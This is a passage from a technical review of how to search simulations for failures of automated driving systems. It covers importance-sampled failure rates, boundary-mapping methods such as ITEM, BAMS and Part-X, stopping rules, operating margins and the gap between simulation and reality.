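Nobody knows this detector's true failure probability, so the estimate of 0.0058 can't be checked independently. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. For example, suppose the detector failed at every glide slope above 4.5 degrees and nowhere else. Raising the standard deviation of the glide slope from 0.5 to 0.6 degrees would then increase the failure probability almost fivefold, from about 0.13% to 0.62%, without changing the detector or the map of its failures.

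### From a share of runs to a failure rate

In the ablation, the same system produced failure shares from 4.4% to 70.7%, depending only on how the search chose its runs. A small example with invented numbers shows how importance sampling removes this effect. Suppose a tester makes 100 cut-in runs, most of them at short gaps, and has traffic data on how common each gap is:

| Starting gap | Share of real cut-ins | Runs | Hazardous runs | Weight per run |
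|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–45 m | 0.1% | 40 | 38 | 0.0025 |
| 45–50 m | 0.9% | 40 | 16 | 0.0225 |
| 50–110 m | 99% | 20 | 0 | 4.95 |

More than half of the runs (54%) were hazardous. The weight of a run is the share of real cut-ins in its row divided by the share of test runs there. For the shortest gaps that is 0.001/0.4 = 0.0025. If the runs within each row are typical of real cut-ins at those gaps, the estimated rate of hazardous cut-ins is the sum of the hazardous runs' weights divided by the number of runs:

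$$\frac{38 \times 0.0025 + 16 \times 0.0225}{100} = 0.0046, \text{ or about } 0.5\%.$$

This estimate is fragile because only 20 runs represent 99% of traffic. One hazardous result among them would have raised the estimate to 5.4%. With no hazardous results in 20 runs, the true rate at those gaps could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A search that concentrates on the edge can easily leave this few runs to represent most of the traffic.

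The example also shows why refinement can help estimate failure rates. Results in the middle row are the least predictable, and gaps of that length are nine times as common as the shortest ones. The most precise estimate of the overall rate therefore comes from making about 20 times as many runs in the middle row as in the top one. Another hazardous result at 35 m would add very little to that estimate.

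A rule that always takes the highest score gives the tester no selection probabilities to weight individual runs by. For systems with repeatable results, Moss and colleagues therefore apply the operational likelihood to the finished map. They lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the surrogate model and calculate

$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

where $g(x_i)$ is 1 if the model predicts a failure at point $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is quick for two parameters, but a third one at the same spacing would need 125 million predictions. It also carries any mistake in the map into the failure rate, since an undiscovered domain adds nothing to the sum.

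When the same scenario can both pass and fail, the method draws scenarios at random according to the scores and records the probabilities so that it can weight the actual results. In a test on a simulated agent that has to find its position from noisy readings, about 9% of the method's runs produced a rare kind of failure, compared with 0.041% of runs drawn directly from the operating conditions.

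### Choosing runs for the failure rate itself

Other researchers build the failure rate into the score instead of giving each aim its own turn. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, measure the remaining uncertainty about the accident rate by

$$U = \int \sqrt{h(x)\,(1-h(x))}\;p(x)\,dx$$

and choose the run that they expect to reduce $U$ the most. The boundary score appears again, as a square root and with the full operational likelihood. A common scenario can therefore matter more than one exactly on the edge. A scenario with a 5% chance of an accident contributes over four times as much to $U$ as an evenly balanced one that is ten times rarer.

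They tested this on a cut-in with two parameters, the gap and the closing speed at the moment of the cut-in, and took the likelihoods from 414,770 real cut-ins. After 16 random runs, most of the chosen runs lay close to the accident boundary. When each search used 83 runs in total, at least 70% of 200 repeated searches came within 10% of the true accident rate. An earlier importance-sampling method needed 121 runs for similar accuracy, and also needed a low-compute model of the car's behaviour in advance.

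Gong and colleagues then added a faster, cruder simulation that updated the vehicles' positions less often. For each run, their method chose the version expected to reduce $U$ most per unit of computation. This roughly halved the total computation when the crude version used time steps of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds instead of 0.2. In the search they plot, the crude runs were scattered across the space, while the detailed ones clustered along the boundary, where a small error can change the outcome. A tester who has a fast simulator could also use it to explore and use the detailed one to refine the boundary.

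The crude simulation has to be reasonably accurate, though. Used alone with 5-second steps, it overestimated the accident rate by 217% because it predicted accidents in an area that was safe. Gong and colleagues' method then used fewer crude runs, but it no longer reached the required accuracy sooner than detailed runs alone.

This evidence comes from scenario testing with real traffic data, so it applies more directly than most. The main reservation is that the system under test was the Intelligent Driver Model, the same smooth formula that Wang and colleagues found easy to learn. The search also had only two parameters.

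#### Recorded driving instead of parameters

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, use a similar score at the self-driving company Waymo. Their method, BAMS, chooses the simulations that should most reduce the average of $h(1-h)$ over a large set of recorded driving. It gives more weight to situations that resemble many others and to situations unlike any the tester has already run. BAMS found ten times as many problems as either random sampling or importance sampling. The variance of its estimated failure rate was 15 times smaller than with random sampling and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling.

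This is good evidence that one search can both find failures and estimate their rate. It is less useful to a tester who wants to map the boundary. The dataset contained 44,911 recorded driving segments, each described by a neural network's numerical summary. An engineer could not use a boundary in the space of such summaries to find the gap or speed at which the car starts to fail.

#### Estimating the benefit of a braking system

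In *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, Yang, Imberg and colleagues estimated how much an automatic emergency brake would reduce crashes, impact speeds and injuries. They started from 44 real rear-end crashes and varied how long the driver looked away from the road (67 values) and how hard the driver braked (15 values). They simulated every combination with and without the system, 88,440 runs in all, so that they could compare each sampling method's estimates with the true values.

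Their *active sampling* method trains a model on the results so far and chooses each scenario $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$w_i\sqrt{\hat p_i\left[(\hat y_i - \hat\mu)^2 + \sigma_i^2\right]}.$$

Here $w_i$ is how likely the scenario is, $\hat p_i$ the predicted chance of a crash without the system, $\hat y_i$ the predicted benefit of the system, $\hat\mu$ the estimated average benefit and $\sigma_i$ the uncertainty in $\hat y_i$. The rule favours common crashes in which the benefit is unusual or hard to predict. If the tester wants to estimate the share of crashes that the system avoids, $\sigma_i^2$ is the predicted chance of a crash with the system times the predicted chance of no crash, so this rule also includes the boundary score.

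Active sampling was more accurate than importance sampling with fixed probabilities, except in small samples. Skipping runs whose outcomes could be deduced from earlier ones helped even more. A longer glance away or weaker braking never makes a rear-end crash less severe. If the car avoids a crash after a two-second glance, it will also avoid one after any shorter glance with the same or harder braking, so the tester can skip those runs. With 6,000 simulations, skipping such runs cut the error of active sampling by 32% to 89%, depending on the quantity estimated. When Yang and colleagues did this or sampled each of the 44 crashes separately, importance sampling was about as accurate as active sampling.

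The same logic would speed up a boundary search, because each run settles the result for a whole block of scenarios. But if a tester assumed that a longer gap in a cut-in is never more dangerous, the search would miss a second domain like the one at gaps of 83 to 86 m in the sensor-switch example. Such logic is safer for simple physical relationships than for the behaviour of complex driving software, and checking it with some runs in the skipped areas reduces the risk.

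The sampling results apply well when testers want an average, such as the number of crashes avoided, but Yang and colleagues warn that their methods may be less effective at finding corner cases or extreme scenarios.

### Severe failures far from the edge

A failure well inside a hazardous domain scores almost nothing on $h(1-h)$ because its predicted probability is already close to 1, even though it may be the most harmful failure. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, saw this effect when they tested BAMS on a four-legged robot that had to walk at commanded speeds. They counted a run as a failure if the robot's average speed error exceeded 0.7, and BAMS concentrated on runs near that threshold. About 50% of its runs failed, close to the 60% for their own method, but none of its runs reached an error of 1.0,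 compared with about 20% for theirs.

Parashar and colleagues gave each search only 30 runs and repeated it with just two random seeds, so the percentages are rough, but the result fits what the formula implies. A tester who relies on a boundary score should expect mostly borderline failures, and needs separate runs to find out how severe failures can get.

Parashar and colleagues also tested a system that detects vehicles in driving images, using their full method and versions with parts switched off. With exploration alone, 11% of runs failed and the failures were widely spread (0.91 on their measure of distance between failures). Without exploration, 30% to 32% failed, but the spread fell to between 0.48 and 0.60. With the full method, 24% failed and the spread was 0.78. The trade-off is the same as in the two-squares problem, though the inputs here are far more complicated.

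When only the number of failures matters, a search can ignore the boundary. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a fast simulator with a detailed one to test driving systems, including Autoware's emergency braking and its response to cut-ins. Across three case studies, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as a search that used a surrogate model. These tests are close to industrial practice, but a failure count doesn't show whether the failures come from one fault or several. A worst-case search has the same weakness when its runs cluster around a single peak.

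### Boundary samples for learned safe sets

Two recent studies outside scenario testing compare boundary samples with other samples more directly. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that has to overtake another and fly through a gate. They wanted to find the *reachable set*, all the starting states from which the drone can do this without breaking a safety rule. They took a first estimate from a neural network and corrected it with simulated flights that started either from states near the estimated boundary or from random ones.

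Both ways of choosing flights needed a similar number before the search stopped, but the sets corrected with boundary flights tended to misclassify fewer states. Deglurkar and colleagues explain that the stopping point depends on a separate set of check flights and on how much the model learns from each new flight, so a better choice of flights does not necessarily end the search sooner. The method's design probably contributed too, because it multiplies the scores by 0.95 after every flight and stops once they are low enough, which pushes both versions to stop after a similar number.

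For scenario testing, this suggests that boundary runs may improve the map for a given budget rather than reduce the budget needed. The evidence is limited. The tests varied only two to four of the drone's 12 state dimensions and used ten random seeds, and the results leave out some failed searches. The method also started from a fairly good guess of the whole set. A tester of new driving software usually has no such guess, so random runs should be more valuable there.

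Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained neural networks to recognise the states from which a racing car can still stay on the track. A *safety filter* uses this safe set to correct the driver's steering and acceleration before the car leaves the set. In each training set, 40% of the samples came from the interior of the safe set and 60% from its boundary. The researchers spread the boundary samples uniformly in one version and, in the other, took them from trajectories that only just stay on the track, which they calculated backwards in time from the moment the car touches the edge.

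With a small network and short training, the calculated samples cut the failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30. They also raised the overlap with a reference set (the shared area divided by the combined area) from 0.40 to 0.70. The advantage shrank with longer training. In a larger network trained for more than twice as long, the overlap was 0.75 with the calculated samples and 0.72 without them.

Both versions used 60% boundary samples, so Dallas and colleagues' experiment can't show that 60% is the right share. It shows that some parts of a boundary are more informative than others, which supports selecting boundary samples carefully. The calculation requires the car's equations of motion, so the method transfers only to systems with a known physical model. A tester of black-box driving software doesn't have one.

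### Matching the division to the purpose

No experiment has compared different divisions of the same budget on full driving software for each purpose. The shares below are a judgement based on the evidence above, and a tester should treat them as a starting point:

| Purpose | Exploration | Boundary refinement | Hazard collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Setting operating limits | 40% | 50% | 10% |
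| Estimating a failure rate | one third | one third | one third |

**Debugging.** Developers need examples of as many different faults as possible, including the most severe. Hazard collection supplies the examples, and exploration keeps them from all showing the same fault. An exact boundary is of little use at this stage because it will move when the developers change the software. The experiments by Moss and colleagues and by Parashar and colleagues support the need for exploration, but the 30% is a guess. Once the failures in a domain have an obvious common cause, the remaining runs are better used elsewhere.

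**Setting operating limits.** A manufacturer that wants to allow a system only above a certain gap or below a certain speed needs an accurate boundary, so refinement gets the largest share of runs. Exploration gets nearly as many because the map marks any undiscovered failure domain as safe. A few runs deep inside each domain can check for pockets of acceptable scenarios and show how severe the failures become. The evidence for this row is limited. In the ablation, refinement added almost nothing to map agreement after 90 runs, and the better maps in the drone study came from a different kind of problem.

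For estimating a failure rate, the equal split has the most direct support, although Moss and colleagues tested it with only two parameters. All three kinds of run should favour common scenarios. A tester with good traffic data and a smooth metric could instead use a score like that of Gong and colleagues, which divides the runs automatically. In either case, drawing some of the exploration runs directly from real traffic is worthwhile, because the cut-in example shows how much an estimate can depend on a few ordinary scenarios.

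The shares should also change during a search. Most of the early runs should go to exploration, when the tester doesn't yet know how many domains there are. If there are many parameters, exploration should get a larger share throughout. Finding a new domain late is a reason to return to exploration, because there may be others.

A tester who expects to need both operating limits and a failure rate should map the boundary first. The map does not depend on how often each scenario occurs, so the tester can combine it with traffic data from one country and later with data from another. The tester needs new runs only where the new traffic falls in parts of the space that the first search covered thinly.

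## Deciding when to stop and what the map can support

Before reusing a map in this way, a tester needs to know that it is accurate enough for the search to stop. Wu and colleagues could check their cut-in map against a full grid, but a tester who could run the grid wouldn't need the search. Without a grid, the tester has to check the map using the search's own runs or a modest number of extra ones.

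### ITEM's stopping rule

ITEM trains a second neural network that takes no part in choosing runs and only helps to decide when the search ends. At each check, ITEM:

1. divides the parameter space into equal cells;
2. sets aside one run from every cell that contains any;
3. trains the second network on the remaining runs;
4. compares the network's labels for the set-aside runs with their real results.

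The search stops when the set-aside runs cover at least 80% of the cells and the F2 score on those runs is at least 0.9. The main network trains on all the runs, so it should be slightly better than the network that was tested.

The F2 score is easier to interpret as a count of errors. If the network catches $TP$ hazards, misses $FN$ and raises $FP$ false alarms, then

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}.$$

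The formula weights a missed hazard four times as heavily as a false alarm. This suits safety testing because one extra run can expose a false alarm, whereas a missed hazard stays on the map as an acceptable scenario. Even so, a threshold of 0.9 is not very strict. A network can reach it while missing 12% of the hazards if it raises no false alarms, or with 36% of its alarms false if it misses no hazards.

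In the cut-in test, ITEM checked its stopping criteria after 500 runs and every 250 runs after that. It stopped at the tenth check, after 2,750 runs. Before then, the F2 score on the set-aside runs had passed 0.9 several times while the score across the full grid was still low, and only the coverage requirement kept the search going.

Wu and colleagues write that the F2 score across the grid had just reached 0.9 when the search stopped, but their results table gives 0.947 for the same number of runs. They don't explain the difference, though the two figures might come from separate searches. With no false alarms, a score of 0.9 means missing 12% of the hazards and 0.947 means missing 6.5%, so the gap matters to anyone relying on the stopping rule.

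### Why held-back runs can mislead

Taking one run per cell stops heavily sampled cells from dominating the test, but it doesn't correct for uneven sampling within a cell. Suppose hazards fill a tenth of a cell, and the search, which targeted hazards, made half of its runs in the cell within that tenth. One of those runs picked at random is then hazardous half of the time.

If hazards are overrepresented in the set-aside runs, the score can rise without any improvement in the network. For example, a network might catch 90% of hazards and raise a false alarm for 2% of acceptable scenarios. If hazards make up 5% of the parameter space, its F2 score over the whole space is 0.85. If they make up 20% of the set-aside runs, the same network scores 0.90 on those runs and passes.

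The score can also understate the map's accuracy, because a boundary search leaves many test runs close to the threshold, where labels are hardest to predict. But those runs also have close neighbours in the training data, which makes them easier to predict. The tester can't tell from the score which effect is stronger.

Chance also affects the measured recall. With ten divisions per parameter, the cut-in has 1,000 cells, and 80% coverage gives 800 set-aside runs. If 40 of them are hazardous and the network identifies 36, its recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 97%. Repeating the check makes it more likely that the network will pass by luck.

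Coverage is more informative when the cells are smaller. A hazardous domain that takes up one part in 19,000 of the space fills only about a twentieth of one of these 1,000 cells, so a single run in the right cell would probably miss it. But small cells quickly become impractical as parameters are added. With six parameters and ten divisions each, 80% coverage takes at least 800,000 runs. Three divisions each would require only 584 runs, but every cell would span a third of each parameter's range.

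A simple remedy is to finish the map and then make random runs in the region it marks as acceptable. If 300 such runs produce no hazard, the tester can say with 95% confidence that hazards fill less than 1% of that region. This holds regardless of how the search chose its earlier runs, and for the cut-in it would add about 11% to the simulation effort. If one of the new runs is hazardous, the tester can correct the map but needs a fresh set of random runs to confirm the corrected version.

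### From hazardous runs to boxes

ITEM turns its results into box-shaped domains because a box has exact limits and a volume that is easy to calculate. It keeps only the subspaces that contain hazardous runs and draws the smallest box around those runs in each one. It then merges the boxes of subspaces that came from the same split, and finally merges any boxes that overlap in every parameter.

Wu and colleagues score the volume of the boxes by averaging two shares for each true domain,

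$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{V_{\text{overlap}}}{V_{\text{true}}} + \frac{V_{\text{overlap}}}{V_{\text{found}}}\right),$$

and then averaging over the domains. The first share falls if the box leaves out part of the true domain, and the second falls if the box extends beyond it. The position score compares only the centres.

Both scores describe the true domain by its lowest and highest value in each parameter, which makes it a box too. A perfect score therefore means that ITEM found the right box, and much of that box may be acceptable. The table shows how much of its bounding box a round domain fills:

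| Parameters | Share of the box that a round domain fills |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 8% |

The four-parameter test function has round domains, so even a perfect set of boxes around them would contain mostly acceptable scenarios. Readers cannot tell this from ITEM's volume score of 0.845 on that function.

The averaging also hides errors. A four-parameter box that covers 90% of each side and lies entirely inside the true one has only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of its volume. It gets 0.66 for the first share and 1 for the second, so it scores 0.83 even though a third of the volume is missing. The smaller box leaves out 34% of the hazards if they fill the true box evenly, but only about 2% if they form a ball, because the ball doesn't reach most of the missing outer layer.

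A tester would learn more from two separate figures: the share of hazards outside the boxes and the share of the space inside them that is acceptable. The tester can estimate the second figure by running random scenarios inside each box. Wu and colleagues leave measuring the share of hazardous scenarios within each domain to future work.

### A statistical bound on the failure rate

A random check of the acceptable region bounds how much of its volume is hazardous. To bound how often failures will occur in use, the tester instead draws runs according to their likelihood in operation. This takes many runs when failures are rare. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses boundary sampling to reduce the number.

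They start from a set of starting conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe, and test it in a more detailed simulator. A Gaussian process with the straddle rule and some random runs first learns roughly where failures lie. The method then draws new runs from a mixture, with a share $\alpha$ from the suspected failure region and the rest from the expected operating conditions. It weights each failure to correct for the extra sampling. After $N$ such runs, the true failure probability is at most

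$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

with confidence $1-\beta$. Here $\bar Z$ is the weighted failure rate in the runs and $V$ is the variance of the weighted results.

The guarantee holds even if the Gaussian process is wrong. If the suspected region is in the wrong place, the runs from ordinary operating conditions still count, but the bound is looser. This is a big advantage over the guarantees for level-set searches, which assume a known kernel. The tester needs a formula for the distribution of operating conditions, and the runs must be independent draws from a mixture fixed in advance, so runs already chosen by a boundary search can't count towards $N$.

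Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a cruise-control scenario in which the simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s² and the detailed one allowed only 3 m/s². The failures occupied a thin strip along the edge of the supposedly safe set. The bound exceeded the true failure probability of 0.00845 by an amount that shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for ordinary random sampling.

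The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor that had 12 state dimensions and had to stay between two heights. One million runs gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 with ordinary sampling. The true value was about 0.0137. The learned failure region had missed some failures. Both bounds hold with 99.9999% confidence, which partly explains the large number of runs.

When no run fails, only the last term of the formula remains, and weighting can even be a disadvantage. With $\alpha$ at 0.15, weighted sampling then takes about 10,100 runs to certify a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, while ordinary sampling takes about 3,000. A tester who expects no failures should start with ordinary sampling.

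Any bound of this kind is an average over the whole set. A rare combination of conditions could fail every time without noticeably raising the average, so the bound complements a map but can't replace it.

### Part-X and the F-16

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) is designed to provide both a map and a guarantee. The algorithm splits the parameter space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. It labels a box acceptable if even the worst plausible results there are acceptable, and hazardous if even the best plausible results are hazardous. It splits undecided boxes in two. Labelled boxes still receive some runs, and a box loses its label if the updated model no longer supports it. The search ends when the budget runs out or no undecided box is large enough to split.

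The method bounds the volume of mislabelled space, with a stated probability. The proof assumes that repeated runs agree, that the metric is smooth within separate parts of the space, that the tester knows the kernel settings and that the first runs in each box produce a model that passes cross-validation. The probability is a product with one factor $1-\delta$ for each labelled box, where

$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n}.$$

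In this formula, $n$ is the number of runs in the box, $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, and $p$ is a probability taken from the box's model. Even in the most favourable case, with $p$ equal to 1 and $\alpha$ at 5%, a box with 30 runs contributes a factor of only 0.64. Ten boxes with 500 runs each would give at most 0.72, so a high-confidence guarantee takes far more runs than the search.

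Pedrielli and colleagues applied the method to a simplified model of the F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system. They varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and required it to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. For each starting altitude they made 50 searches of 5,000 runs:

| Starting altitude | Searches that found a crash | Estimated hazardous share, per million | 95% interval |
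|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 687 | 671–702 |
| 2,338 ft | 35 of 50 | 4.9 | 0–12 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 3.3 | 0–9.3 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 of 50 | 3.1 | 0–8.8 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 of 50 | 0.004 | 0–0.05 |
| 2,400 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 | none given |

At 2,338.4 ft, 46 of the 50 searches found no crash, although crashes were possible. A tester who ran only one search would probably have concluded that the system was safe there. The estimated share is more informative because it stays above zero when the model predicts near misses. But it barely changes between 2,338.4 ft, where crashes exist, and 2,338.5 ft, where no search found any. Both intervals also include zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call such a result inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or resume sampling.

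Their results on mathematical functions again show how much boxes can overestimate the hazardous area. On one function with two parameters, the hazardous and undecided boxes together covered almost four times the true hazardous area, while the area predicted by the Gaussian processes was within 1% of the true value.

The latest version, the journal article *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, 2023), recommends the method as a way to judge whether a test campaign is large enough. The tester adds runs until the estimated probability of undiscovered failures is acceptably low. The article leaves systems whose results vary between identical runs to future work, so the method does not yet cover many driving simulators.

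### Setting operating limits

A manufacturer can use a map to decide where a system may operate, but it can only set limits on conditions that it can control or at least detect in time. It can't forbid other drivers to cut in at 40 m, but it can cap the car's speed, increase its following distance or switch the system off in heavy rain. ITEM's cut-in map can't support a speed limit because the car starts at 30 m/s in every run. To set one, the tester would have to make the car's speed a parameter and look for the highest speed at which all reasonably foreseeable cut-ins are acceptable.

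The F-16 case translates more directly into an operating limit. In the simulation, starting altitude determines whether any combination of the three angles leads to a crash, so a minimum starting altitude could exclude the hazardous region. A minimum of 2,338.5 ft would be reckless, though, because the worst flight from that altitude cleared the ground by less than an inch. The worst flight from 2,400 ft cleared it by about 62 ft.

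A limit therefore needs a margin, which can be set with a safety tolerance zone or by adding up the known errors. Suppose the simulated boundary for a cut-in lies at a gap of 47.3 m, the search has located it to within 0.5 m, the car's sensors can be off by 1 m, and the simulator can be off by up to 4 m. The scenario is then reliably acceptable only at gaps of at least 52.8 m. Further searching could reduce this 5.5 m margin by at most 0.5 m, while a better simulator could reduce it by up to 4 m.

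### Comparing software versions

A map applies to only one version of the software, but repeating the whole search after every update would take many simulations. The old boundary is a good place to start the new search, because a small change in the software is most likely to alter results there.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used boundary cases to compare four versions of the lane-keeping network Dave-2, saved at different stages of training. Their tool, GENBO, looks for two starting states that differ only slightly in position, speed or direction, such that the car stays in its lane from one and leaves it from the other. It makes a state gradually harder, then uses repeated halving to find where the network starts to fail. Biagiola and Tonella then started each version from the boundary states found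 for the others.

The least trained version stayed in its lane from 30% of the states that the next version could barely handle, and from 20% of those where the next version failed. In the reverse test, the better version succeeded from 99% of the states that the least trained version could barely handle, and from 96% of those where it failed. All four versions could drive the training track without an error from a normal start, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference between them. The two best versions also performed about equally in this comparison.

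When comparing two versions of a system, it is important to use test cases found with each. If a tester reruns only the old version's failures, a new version that fixes them looks better even if it now fails elsewhere. Boundary cases found with the new version can reveal those failures, but some exploration is still necessary in case the update has created a hazardous region far from any known boundary.

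### Retraining on boundary states

Boundary cases can also serve as training data. Biagiola and Tonella took the two best versions and let an autopilot with full knowledge of the track drive for five seconds from each failing state. They added the camera images and the autopilot's steering to the original training data and retrained the network from scratch. This added roughly 500 images to about 5,000, at 20 images per second and about five states per search.

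They repeated the search and the retraining nine times and tested every network 100 times on each of eight new tracks. For comparison, they also retrained with states from a simple evolutionary search:

| Version | Before retraining | With GENBO's states | With the evolutionary search's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second best | 8.8% | 32.8% | 22.8% |
| Best | 18.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% |

GENBO's states raised the average share of successful drives 3.7-fold for one version and 1.7-fold for the other, without any loss on the original track. Most of the gain came from tracks the network could already complete some of the time. On one such track, the second-best version's success rate rose from 21% to 87%. Success rates mostly stayed at or near zero on tracks where a version had never succeeded.

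This is encouraging, but it does not show that states on the boundary are better training data than other difficult states. The original data came from an autopilot that kept to the middle of the lane, so the network had seen few examples of recovering from a bad position. Random off-centre starts might have helped as much, but the experiment did not test them. The evolutionary search found only about one boundary pair per run, so its weaker results may reflect less data. The study also covers only one small network, one simulator and one task.

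After the network is retrained on boundary cases, the tester can't use those cases as an independent test. Keeping some of them out of the training data avoids this problem.

### Simulator error and track tests

A simulator that is slightly wrong puts the boundary in the wrong place. Where DNDA falls by 0.02 per metre of gap, DNDA values that are 0.1 too low move the boundary by 5 m, just as a threshold 0.1 too high would. The same error rarely matters far from the boundary, where a DNDA of 0.3 instead of 0.2 still counts as acceptable.

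*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two consequences of such errors. A simulator that makes driving safer than it really is hides real failures, which creates false confidence. One that makes driving more hazardous produces false alarms, and developers waste time on faults that exist only in the simulation. On a map, the real hazardous domain extends beyond the simulated one when failures are hidden and falls short of it when there are false alarms. Both can happen along different parts of the same boundary.

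One review covers 235 studies that measure or reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies combine different kinds of measures, such as sensor data, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those 61 don't establish which simulator errors change a test's verdict. For example, a simulator can produce more realistic camera images and still have the car brake at a different gap than it would in reality.

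Paired tests near the boundary would measure how far the simulated boundary is from the real one. The tester chooses a range of scenarios that crosses the simulated boundary, such as gaps from 41 to 53 m at a fixed speed and lane-change time, and runs them on a test track with a soft dummy vehicle. If the simulated car becomes safe at 47.3 m and the real one at 51.3 m, the map understates the safe gap by 4 m there. Repeatedly halving the range keeps the number of gaps to test small, although each gap needs several runs because results near the boundary vary. Simulated and track results would almost always agree far from the boundary, so tests there would add little information about the shift. A few are still worth running to check for faults that don't appear in the simulator.

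The shift at one speed can't simply be applied to the whole map. The table shows how much more gap a car needs if its brakes are weaker than the simulator assumes, or if it starts to brake later:

| Closing speed | Brakes reach 6.5 instead of 7.5 m/s² | Braking starts 0.1 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 4.1 m | 2.0 m |

Weak brakes and a delay are indistinguishable at 10 m/s. Tests at 5 and 20 m/s would separate them, because the effect of weak brakes grows with the square of the closing speed, while the effect of a delay grows in proportion to it. Engineers could then correct the simulator and redraw the map, which is better than adding the same margin everywhere.

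Testers can therefore use the map to choose track tests, spreading most of them along parts of the boundary that matter in real traffic or where different surrogate models disagree. This fits existing safety procedures such as the European SUNRISE project's framework, described by de Gelder and colleagues, which has a separate step for allocating scenarios to suitable test environments.

Recent physical measurements suggest that sensor errors deserve particular attention. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small vehicle with a camera and a depth sensor round two indoor tracks and repeated the same scenarios in simulation. They also tested the real vehicle with simulated sensor data, and with virtual objects added to its real sensor data. Some failures occurred in one set-up but not in another.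 Differences in what the vehicle perceived changed its behaviour more than differences in how it moved, and the set-up with virtual objects came closest to real driving.

These tests used three fixed obstacle layouts and did not vary a parameter in steps across a threshold, so they don't show how far a boundary shifts. A small indoor vehicle may also behave differently from a full-size car. But the set-up with virtual objects could make paired boundary tests much safer. For example, a real car could respond to a virtual vehicle cutting in at 45 m, and a failure would damage nothing.
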